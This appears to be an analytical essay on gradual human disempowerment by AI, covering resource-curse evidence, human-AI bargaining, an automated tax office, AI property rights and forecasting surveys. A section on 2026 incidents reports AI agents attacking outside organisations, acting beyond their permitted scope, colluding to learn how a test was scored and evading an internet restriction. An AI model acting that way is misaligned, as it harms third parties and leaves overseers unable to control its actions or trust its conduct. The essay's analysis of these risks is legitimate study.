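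Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a more revealing comparison. Both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, argue that such differences arose largely because rulers who feared revolt built welfare states.

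So people can have leverage without being useful as workers, if they can cause trouble. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would survive advanced AI, because a regime with automated surveillance and armed drones would have much less to fear. If they are right, automating the work of soldiers and police matters more to ordinary people's power than automating office work.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), argued that earlier studies had confused oil's effects with other lasting differences between countries. They followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that oil harmed democracy. Andersen and Ross, in *The Big Oil Change* (2012), reanalysed the data and argued that oil wealth has tended to block moves to democracy only since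 the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over oil that foreign companies had controlled.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the outcome depends on who receives the income. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems today, so a government would resemble the later oil states only if it took over the systems or taxed them heavily. But private ownership has its own dangers. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) notes that concentrated investment gives technology companies a stronger interest in capturing their regulators.

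### Can owners and voters keep control?

People who no longer work can still own capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique written as rough notes, argues that if machines do all the work and nobody pays them wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could create more systems so cheaply that competition would keep wages low, and governments could tax whatever the systems still earned. Because humans would have the income, they would also remain the customers for culture and could refuse to pay for whatever harmed them.

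The critique does predict great inequality. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of household-held shares, so most people could lose their wages and gain little from the shares they own. But the owners and political leaders would have truthful AI advisers and a strong incentive to keep control, and perhaps only a few dozen of them would need to coordinate. The critique's guess is that *all* humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

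Defenders of Kulveit's argument reply that property is worth only as much as the state's willingness to protect it. Someone who loses her savings today can go back to work, but if wages have gone she has nothing. They also argue that formal authority can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who has long had no real say over them. An AI system that works for a ministry could likewise come to serve the organisation rather than the minister, who would become a figurehead.

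The royal example also supports the other side, because kings noticed they were losing power. They lost it through a civil war, an execution and several revolutions, and gave up some of the rest because they had seen what happened to other kings. This is much more like an open struggle than a gradual drift. But the example does show that holding legal title to something gives little protection against a group that has become stronger.

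Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, expresses the dispute as a bargaining problem between humans and AI. (If AI remains a tool, the humans are bargaining with whoever controls it.) The two sides divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes those resources *s* times as productive in human hands, so people need a share of at least 1/*s* to be as well off as before. An AI that cares only about its own goal compares what it gets from a deal with what it could produce alone. If it would be a fraction θ as productive without people's help, the most it will give them is

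1 − θ + γ

where γ is the damage people could do to it if talks failed, as a fraction of what it could produce at full productivity. With *s* = 4, people need a quarter of the resources.

| AI's productivity without people (θ) | Damage people can do (γ) | Most the AI would give up | Enough for people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 40% | Yes |
| 80% | 0 | 20% | No |
| 80% | 10% | 30% | Yes |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | No |

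People may get less than the maximum, because someone who would lose heavily if talks broke down will accept a poor offer. The table also shows why being useful and being able to cause trouble can substitute for each other, as they did in Oman.

Mohseni concludes that once people have lost both kinds of leverage, their welfare depends on how much the AI cares about them. Abundance makes this less bleak. If AI made resources twenty times as productive, people would need only 5 per cent of them, and even the last row would give them enough. They could then be much richer than today with almost no say in anything. That outcome would pass Mohseni's test but fail Kulveit's.

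Voting is the main form of influence that doesn't depend on being useful. A retired person's vote counts as much as a surgeon's, and pensioners do well in most democracies. However, pensioners live among workers whom the state needs, many of whom expect to draw pensions themselves. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects that growth and democratic governments' capacity to respond will soften AI's harmful effects. But there has never been a country where nearly all citizens were economically unnecessary, so there is no direct evidence of whether free elections would last in one.

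Courts face a similar problem. A judge can rule that the government has acted unlawfully, but other people have to carry out the ruling. Today, officials and police officers may refuse to help a president who defies the court. If software did their jobs, the ruling would have little effect unless somebody had built the software to follow court orders, and neither ownership nor voting would guarantee that.

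Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe a society sliding towards disaster almost without opposition. Kulveit's feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real societies also push back through strikes, new parties and new laws. Jedlička expects the anticipation of powerful AI to cause major conflict before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity". This is a strong objection to any forecast of smooth decline, but a weaker one to the underlying mechanism. Opposition works best while people still have something to withhold, so if it began only at step four, it might come too late.

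### A tax office in three stages

The dispute is easier to judge in a single institution. A hypothetical tax office decides 60,000 disputed returns a year. Its 100 officers each spend 1,500 hours a year on these cases, so each case gets two and a half hours on average. Without AI, the officers get 5 per cent of cases wrong, or 3,000 a year.

The office first buys an AI system that reads each file and suggests a decision. Officers form their own views and often disagree with the system. Managers then notice that the system is wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, so they let it decide and ask officers to sign. As officers retire, the office replaces few of them. Ten officers can spend 15 minutes on each case, but two can spend only three minutes, which is too little time to read the file.

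| | AI advises | AI decides, people check | People sign without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's time per case | About 2.5 hours | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Deliberate errors that officers catch, out of 100 | 80 | 40 | 5 |
| If the AI stops working | Work continues | Long delays | The office closes |
| Who can explain a decision on appeal? | The officer | The officer, with the AI's notes | Only the AI |

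These figures are invented, but a real office could measure every row. The second row is the most useful. An office that only counts how often officers overrule the AI can't tell whether a low figure means that the AI is accurate or that officers aren't checking its decisions. To find out, auditors would have to plant wrong decisions among the real ones and count how many the officers correct. They could also switch the AI off for a week each year.

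By the third stage, officers miss 95 per cent of the system's 1,200 mistakes, so 1,140 taxpayers get a wrong decision, compared with 3,000 when people worked alone. Taxpayers also wait less, and the office costs less to run. This is why *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* warns against assuming that handing over decisions is bad. Given these numbers, it would be hard to argue for going back to people working alone.

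The danger is that an AI can make the same mistake in every case. Human officers make different mistakes, so a badly treated taxpayer may get a better officer on appeal. If the AI misreads a clause about self-employed carers, it misreads it for every such carer in the country. With two officers left, nobody may notice the pattern, and the appeal court may use the same company's model. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which an institution treats human judgement as an expensive delay and bypasses it, staff lose the ability to judge, and their judgement becomes too poor to rely on. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how fast this happens.

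Australia has already had a case of this kind, without any advanced AI. From 2015 its government used software to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. The software averaged a person's annual income evenly across the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work, and officials had largely stopped checking the results by hand. The scheme, known as Robodebt, ran for about four years before the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2020 it agreed to repay A$721 million.

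Robodebt did great harm, but people reversed it. Lawyers, journalists and a parliamentary inquiry could all work out what the software was doing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people can depend on AI without losing power, even if they don't supervise every decision, but that disempowerment becomes permanent when they lose the practical ability to challenge decisions and change the arrangements. The third stage of the imaginary tax office would meet that test only if no outside body could investigate the office and nobody could rebuild it.

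### AI on the side of the taxpayer

AI could also give people back some of this ability. A second AI system from a different company could check all 60,000 decisions, while human auditors might manage a few hundred. A self-employed carer who can't afford a lawyer could get good legal help from software, and people might notice the pattern in the carers' cases within days. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay by a political economist who builds prototypes for self-government, argues for using AI in this way to improve how people govern themselves, but acknowledges that it could equally produce a dystopia.

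*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests. The AI might read every bill, tell its user which ones affect them and negotiate with other people's representatives. Ordinary people have never had this kind of help, although companies have long paid lobbyists for it. AI might also make it easier for rivals to bargain, for example by checking that each country is keeping its side of an agreement.

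These proposals work only if people can trust their representatives. Two AI systems trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and the second would then confirm the first one's error. The company that supplies the representative could favour its own interests without users noticing, and experiments on persuasion suggest that users are bad at spotting false claims. In an interview with Qureshi, the researcher Rose Hadshar describes how such problems compound. When people understand less of what is going on, they are less able to resist a loss of economic power, and both problems make it easier for someone to seize power.

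An AI adviser can warn a citizen that her government is ignoring her, but the warning does not make the government need her. Better advice would therefore help most while people still have votes and work to bargain with. Drago and Laine recommend using that period to build technical defences that protect against AI catastrophes without central control, develop AI that makes workers more useful instead of replacing them, and strengthen democratic institutions. The second is the hardest to secure, because an employer who can choose between the two kinds of AI will usually buy the cheaper one.

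### Should AI agents own property?

At present, an AI agent that rents an office does so on behalf of a person or company, who owns whatever the agent acquires and answers for its actions in court. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting some AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue in their own right. They argue that this would make humans safer, and their argument doesn't depend on AI systems having feelings.

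An AI system that can own nothing has little to lose from attacking people, and people who expect an attack have a reason to strike first. Trade could make peace worth more to the system than an attack. Suppose a successful attack would be worth 50 to it, while trade brings it 10 a year. If it values each year's income a tenth less than the previous year's, the trade is worth 100 in total. But nobody will trade with a partner that can't be held to a contract or can't keep what it earns.

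The argument fails if people have little to offer. If trade brings only 1 a year, it is worth 10 in total, and an attack would gain more. Mohseni says that Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable AI systems from their argument for this reason, since those systems might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. Property rights might therefore prevent conflict for a while and then stop working, by which time AI systems could own a great deal. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni also cites, replies that an AI that doesn't need people has less reason to harm them.

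An older worry among opponents is that companies would use AI "persons" to escape blame. If a delivery robot with no money injured somebody, the victim would gain nothing from a right to sue it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a study of whether the most advanced robots should become "electronic persons", and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea the following year. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person.

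An AI model can run as a million copies, so after an accident it may be hard even to say which one to sue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a registered legal entity called an A-corp, which AI agents would run and people would own. The A-corp would have its own assets, which a court could use to compensate victims.

The paper answers the charge that this would speed up disempowerment by pointing out that the profits from automation have to go somewhere anyway, and that preventing other kinds of disempowerment is a task for politics. It also acknowledges that an owner might find it worthwhile to pay the AI agents a salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. That is a sensible business decision for each owner, but if thousands of owners made it, AI systems could gain real economic power even though people legally owned everything. Requiring owners to disclose such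 payments would at least let governments see this happening.

### Agents that exceeded their limits in 2026

The examples so far have mostly involved AI systems that do what somebody asked, but in 2026 several companies found that theirs did not. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI traced it to its own agents. METR's investigation found that agents meant to work separately had exchanged messages and cooperated. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how their cybersecurity test was scored.

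At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that had been set up wrongly, in incidents going back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026). It reported a fourth incident in September. That month the UK's AI Security Institute published results for an early version of GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. In some simulation runs, the model attacked targets outside its permitted scope, and did so more often than an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

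In August OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got round a restriction on internet access during training, and the company announced a much broader pause for its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

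These events show that people could still switch the systems off, and that two companies were willing to do so even though it put them at some disadvantage. This is evidence against the strongest version of step four, in which competition leaves nobody any choice. But the pauses lasted weeks, and Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to longer ones. In February it dropped a promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

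Being able to stop a system is also different from controlling it while it runs. Hugging Face disclosed the incident before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, which suggests that OpenAI was not watching closely enough to intervene in time. However, cybersecurity tests encourage the behaviour that went wrong, and results obtained without safeguards are weak evidence of how often an office assistant would misbehave.

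The incidents are weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if AI is perfectly obedient. The companies paused mainly training and testing, which no hospital or tax office depends on. A government that wanted to switch off the system in the third-stage tax office would have to stop collecting disputed taxes until it had hired and trained new officers.

### What governments did

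The American government relied mainly on voluntary measures. In September, President Trump rejected binding guardrails. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but no court can enforce it (Associated Press, September 2026). The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating leading AI companies, although the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack, according to Axios. New York State's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027.

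The European Union had binding rules, but a law that came into force on 27 July postponed those for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The postponed rules require human oversight of many systems used in public services and courts, so the delay gives bodies such as the tax office more time to adopt AI before that duty applies.

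Since 15 July, new rules in China have covered a different kind of human–AI interaction, in which services imitate a human companion. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable some humanlike agents. On 25 September the United States announced that it had agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks.

Most of these laws were under way before the July attack, so they are weak evidence of how fast governments can react. The accord and the channel with China came less than twelve weeks after the attack, which is quick for governments, but neither gives anyone the power to stop a company that won't stop voluntarily. Jedlička's prediction of resistance looks better. By early October, a senator was investigating OpenAI, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, New York's city council had held a hearing on AI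 risk, and OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules. They all used ordinary political means, while AI companies still needed staff, customers and permission to build.

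## What forecasters expect and how well such forecasts have done

How long AI companies will keep needing staff and public permission depends partly on how fast AI develops and how it affects the economy. Several groups have asked experts for numerical estimates of both.

Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey on AI's economic effects between October 2025 and February 2026. They collected forecasts for the United States from 69 economists, 52 people who work for AI companies or on AI policy, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. The questions took about eight hours to answer. Although the researchers paid experts $100 an hour, only about 3 per cent of those they invited finished. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than the invited group, so the researchers reweighted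 their answers to correct for this.

The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by about 2.5 per cent a year up to 2030, and the economists gave the same figure for the late 2040s. This is slightly higher than most official forecasts, which are nearer 2 per cent, but very far from a production revolution.

### If AI overtakes people by 2030

These modest forecasts don't come from doubts that AI will improve. The survey described three levels that AI might reach by 2030, and counted an ability only if AI could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

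| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all such jobs that take five days; taxis drive themselves anywhere people can drive | 47% |
| Rapid | Most mental and physical work better than people; years of research in months or days | 14% |

The economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61 per cent chance. They also forecast what the economy would look like in 2050 under the rapid scenario.

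| Median forecast for 2050 | Growth per year | Adults working or looking for work | Wealth owned by the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent level, for comparison | 2.4% | 62.6% | 71.2% |
| Economists, all scenarios | 2.5% | 58.3% | 75% |
| Economists, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 55.0% | 80% |
| Superforecasters, rapid scenario | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public, rapid scenario | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |
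| AI experts, rapid scenario | 5.3% | 54.0% | 80% |

By the economists' figures, rapid progress would make the economy of 2050 a quarter larger than it would otherwise be, and about 10 million people would have left the labour force because of AI. That is a big change, but the United States has seen similar figures before. Karger and colleagues point out that the richest tenth last owned 80 per cent of the wealth in 1939, and that growth averaged about 4 per cent a year between 1951 and 1973. No group's median forecast came anywhere near explosive growth.

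Growth of 3.5 per cent seems oddly low for a time two decades after machines have overtaken people at most kinds of work. In their written explanations, the economists mentioned slow diffusion, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of chips and electricity. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, and the researchers accept that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it. The economists were also very unsure. For the rapid scenario, the typical economist's 80 per cent interval ran from 1 to 7 per cent for growth in 2050 and from 45.5 to 61 per cent for labour-force participation.

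### What the economists disagree about

Two economists can make different forecasts because one thinks highly capable AI is more likely, or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Karger and colleagues tried to separate these two kinds of disagreement. About 80 per cent of the variation in forecasts of economic growth in 2050 came from each person's own uncertainty. Another 19.4 per cent came from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement about which scenario would happen. For labour-force participation, disagreement within a given scenario accounted for 39.7 per cent of the variation, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for 0.2 per cent.

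In the forecasts for 2030, the middle half of the economists expected growth of between 2.9 and 4.5 per cent if progress was rapid, a gap of 1.6 percentage points. The middle half put the chance of rapid progress at between 7 and 20 per cent, but moving from one end of that range to the other would change an economist's overall growth forecast by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The calculation treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so it counts disagreement about which of the two is likelier as disagreement about economics. The economists' views on AI differed most on this point, with the middle half putting the chance of slow progress between 17 and 60 per cent. This probably doesn't overturn the result, because the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 percentage points apart. A bigger problem is that the "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so one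 economist may have imagined AI that just meets the description while another imagined AI that goes far beyond it.

Economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. Disagreement about whether such AI is coming is much larger between AI companies and everyone else. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic, which published the survey. About 91 per cent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. In both groups, though, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

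The economists and the public also wanted different policies. Among the economists, 72 per cent supported retraining for displaced workers, but only 14 per cent supported a government job guarantee, which 57 per cent of the public favoured.

### Arrival dates and what has to arrive

Forecasts of when AI will match people range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because they are about different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the views of a standing panel in April and May 2026. The panel defines AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that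 such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The "if so" makes the second figure conditional on the first, so the chance by 2050 is the product of the two, or about 40 per cent. The experts' overall chance reaches 50 per cent only in the late 2050s.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the median date for automating every occupation was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap makes little sense.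 The wording of the questions must have changed what respondents pictured.

Even the figure of 2042 depends partly on how analysts process the survey answers. Respondents give a few pairs of years and probabilities rather than single dates. Analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and decide how to combine the curves, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

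In July 2026, Metaculus listed dates of August 2028 and October 2032 for two popular questions on general AI. The AI Futures Project forecasts steps towards an intelligence explosion. One step is the "Automated Coder", which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

| What has to happen | Who made the forecast | Date |
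|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI in an intelligence explosion | A small group of specialists | 2027 |
| AI passes a simple conversation test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a hard video game | Metaculus users | 2028 |
| AI passes a long conversation test, exams and coding tests, and assembles a model car | Metaculus users | 2032 |
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Published AI researchers | 2042 |
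| AI beats strong professionals at nearly all desk work | Expert panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines can do every occupation | Published AI researchers | 2098 |

The top three rows are almost entirely about the next decade. If all three events happened twenty years late, the forecasts would be badly wrong, but AI could still transform civilisation well before 2100. The panel's 80 per cent and the date of 2098 are much more useful for the century as a whole. The 2098 date means roughly even odds that full automation will be possible by 2100. None of the six events is itself a transformation of society.

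The panel did answer a similar question, about AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On this scale, electricity is a technology of the century (level 8) and agriculture is a technology of the millennium (level 9). On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8 and another 35 per cent to level 9 or above. This is a surprisingly high probability of something like Karnofsky's strict definition within fourteen years. It is hard to reconcile with Karger's survey, where even the AI experts' overall median forecast for growth in 2050 was only 3 per cent. The respondents were different people, and a great change need not raise output. People may also answer much the same question very differently when asked to compare AI with farming than when shown a chart of past growth.

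### Three predictions of too much change

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In 1985 they could not reliably understand speech or walk across a room. Simon also predicted, correctly, that people would go on doing whatever they were relatively best at, so he did not expect mass unemployment.

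A group of activists and academics, including the chemist Linus Pauling, had taken the opposite view a year earlier. Their memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, "The Triple Revolution", argued that computers and automatic machinery would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. It argued that people could then no longer rely on jobs for income, so the government should guarantee everyone an income. American unemployment fell from about 5 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent by 1969, and the number of people in work roughly doubled between 1964 and 2000.

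The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1930 that within a hundred years living standards in the leading economies would be four to eight times as high, and that a fifteen-hour working week might be enough. His growth forecast was very good. Output per person has since risen about fivefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. But with four years of the forecast period left, full-time employees in both countries still work more than twice the fifteen hours he suggested.

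Simon was wrong about the technology, and the memorandum was wrong about how automation would affect employment. Keynes predicted growth correctly but not how people would use it. Karger's economists disagree mostly about the kind of question that the memorandum and Keynes got wrong, and better AI test scores would not have corrected either mistake.

### Recent predictions of too little

Forecasters have lately underestimated what AI would be able to do. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

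AI soon progressed to harder mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). An AI-generated solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, was public by September 2026, according to *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026). In November thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann Hypothesis, in a form that a computer can check.

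Mathematicians will need time to confirm that these proofs answer the official questions. If the proofs do, the experts were not wrong about the outcome, which they had called more likely than not, but their timing looks poor. A 60 per cent chance spread evenly over the years to 2040 implies only about a 7 per cent chance by September 2026.

Expert dates for human-level AI have also moved closer. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts' median was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every group of forecasters it reviewed had shortened its estimates, and that none was especially reliable. The shift is less dramatic over a longer period, because the experts Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) already gave even odds of human-level AI arriving around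 2040 to 2050.

Some recent forecasts have been too cautious, but *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could do, and Naam finds that this error grew between June and October 2026. The AI Futures Project has also revised its forecasts more than once. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In November 2026 the group titled its new update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Because these forecasts moved by several years and back again in under two years, they are not precise enough to distinguish 2027 from 2031.

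### How much such a record can tell us

The cases above fit fairly well with the idea that forecasters expect too little from the technology and too much from its effects on society, but people remember these cases because the forecasts missed by so much. People rarely quote the economists of 1965 who expected computers to spread gradually through offices. Famous failures show that well-informed people can be wrong by decades, and sometimes why. Measuring how often this happens would require a list of all the forecasts made at the time, including the dull and correct ones.

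If forecasters give a 2.3 per cent chance to each of 43 unrelated events, about one of them should happen on average even if every probability is right. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions, so the mathematics olympiad surprise alone is weak evidence that forecasters are generally overcautious. Several surprises in the same direction are better evidence, unless they share a cause. For example, a single unexpected improvement in AI reasoning could have upset every forecast about mathematics at once.

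A survey median might seem safer than the word of one famous economist, since individual errors partly cancel out. Shared errors don't. Suppose that each expert's date for human-level AI contains a personal error, typically of *p* years, and an error of *s* years that all the experts share because they have read the same papers and seen the same demonstrations. With *n* experts, the typical error of their average is

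√(*s*² + *p*²/*n*)

If each expert's individual error (*p*) is typically 20 years and the error they all share (*s*) is typically 10, the combined forecast of a hundred experts would typically be wrong by 10.2 years, and that of the 1,580 whose answers AI Impacts analysed by 10.0. Asking more people makes the median more stable from one survey to the next but doesn't bring it much closer to the truth.

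When forecasters share an error, experience usually reveals it. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and superforecasters earned that name by answering political questions that were mostly settled within about a year. Nobody has seen human-level AI arrive, so, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, experts can't have a track record of predicting it. The experts who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't. Only 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

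The medians are still useful as a record of informed opinion, and they make it hard to dismiss human-level AI this century as a fringe idea. The forecasts in Karger's survey can also be checked when the figures for 2030 are in. However, if AI progress turns out to be slow or moderate, as the economists think most likely, those figures will let us judge forecasts about a fairly familiar economy, but not about one in which machines can do nearly all the work.
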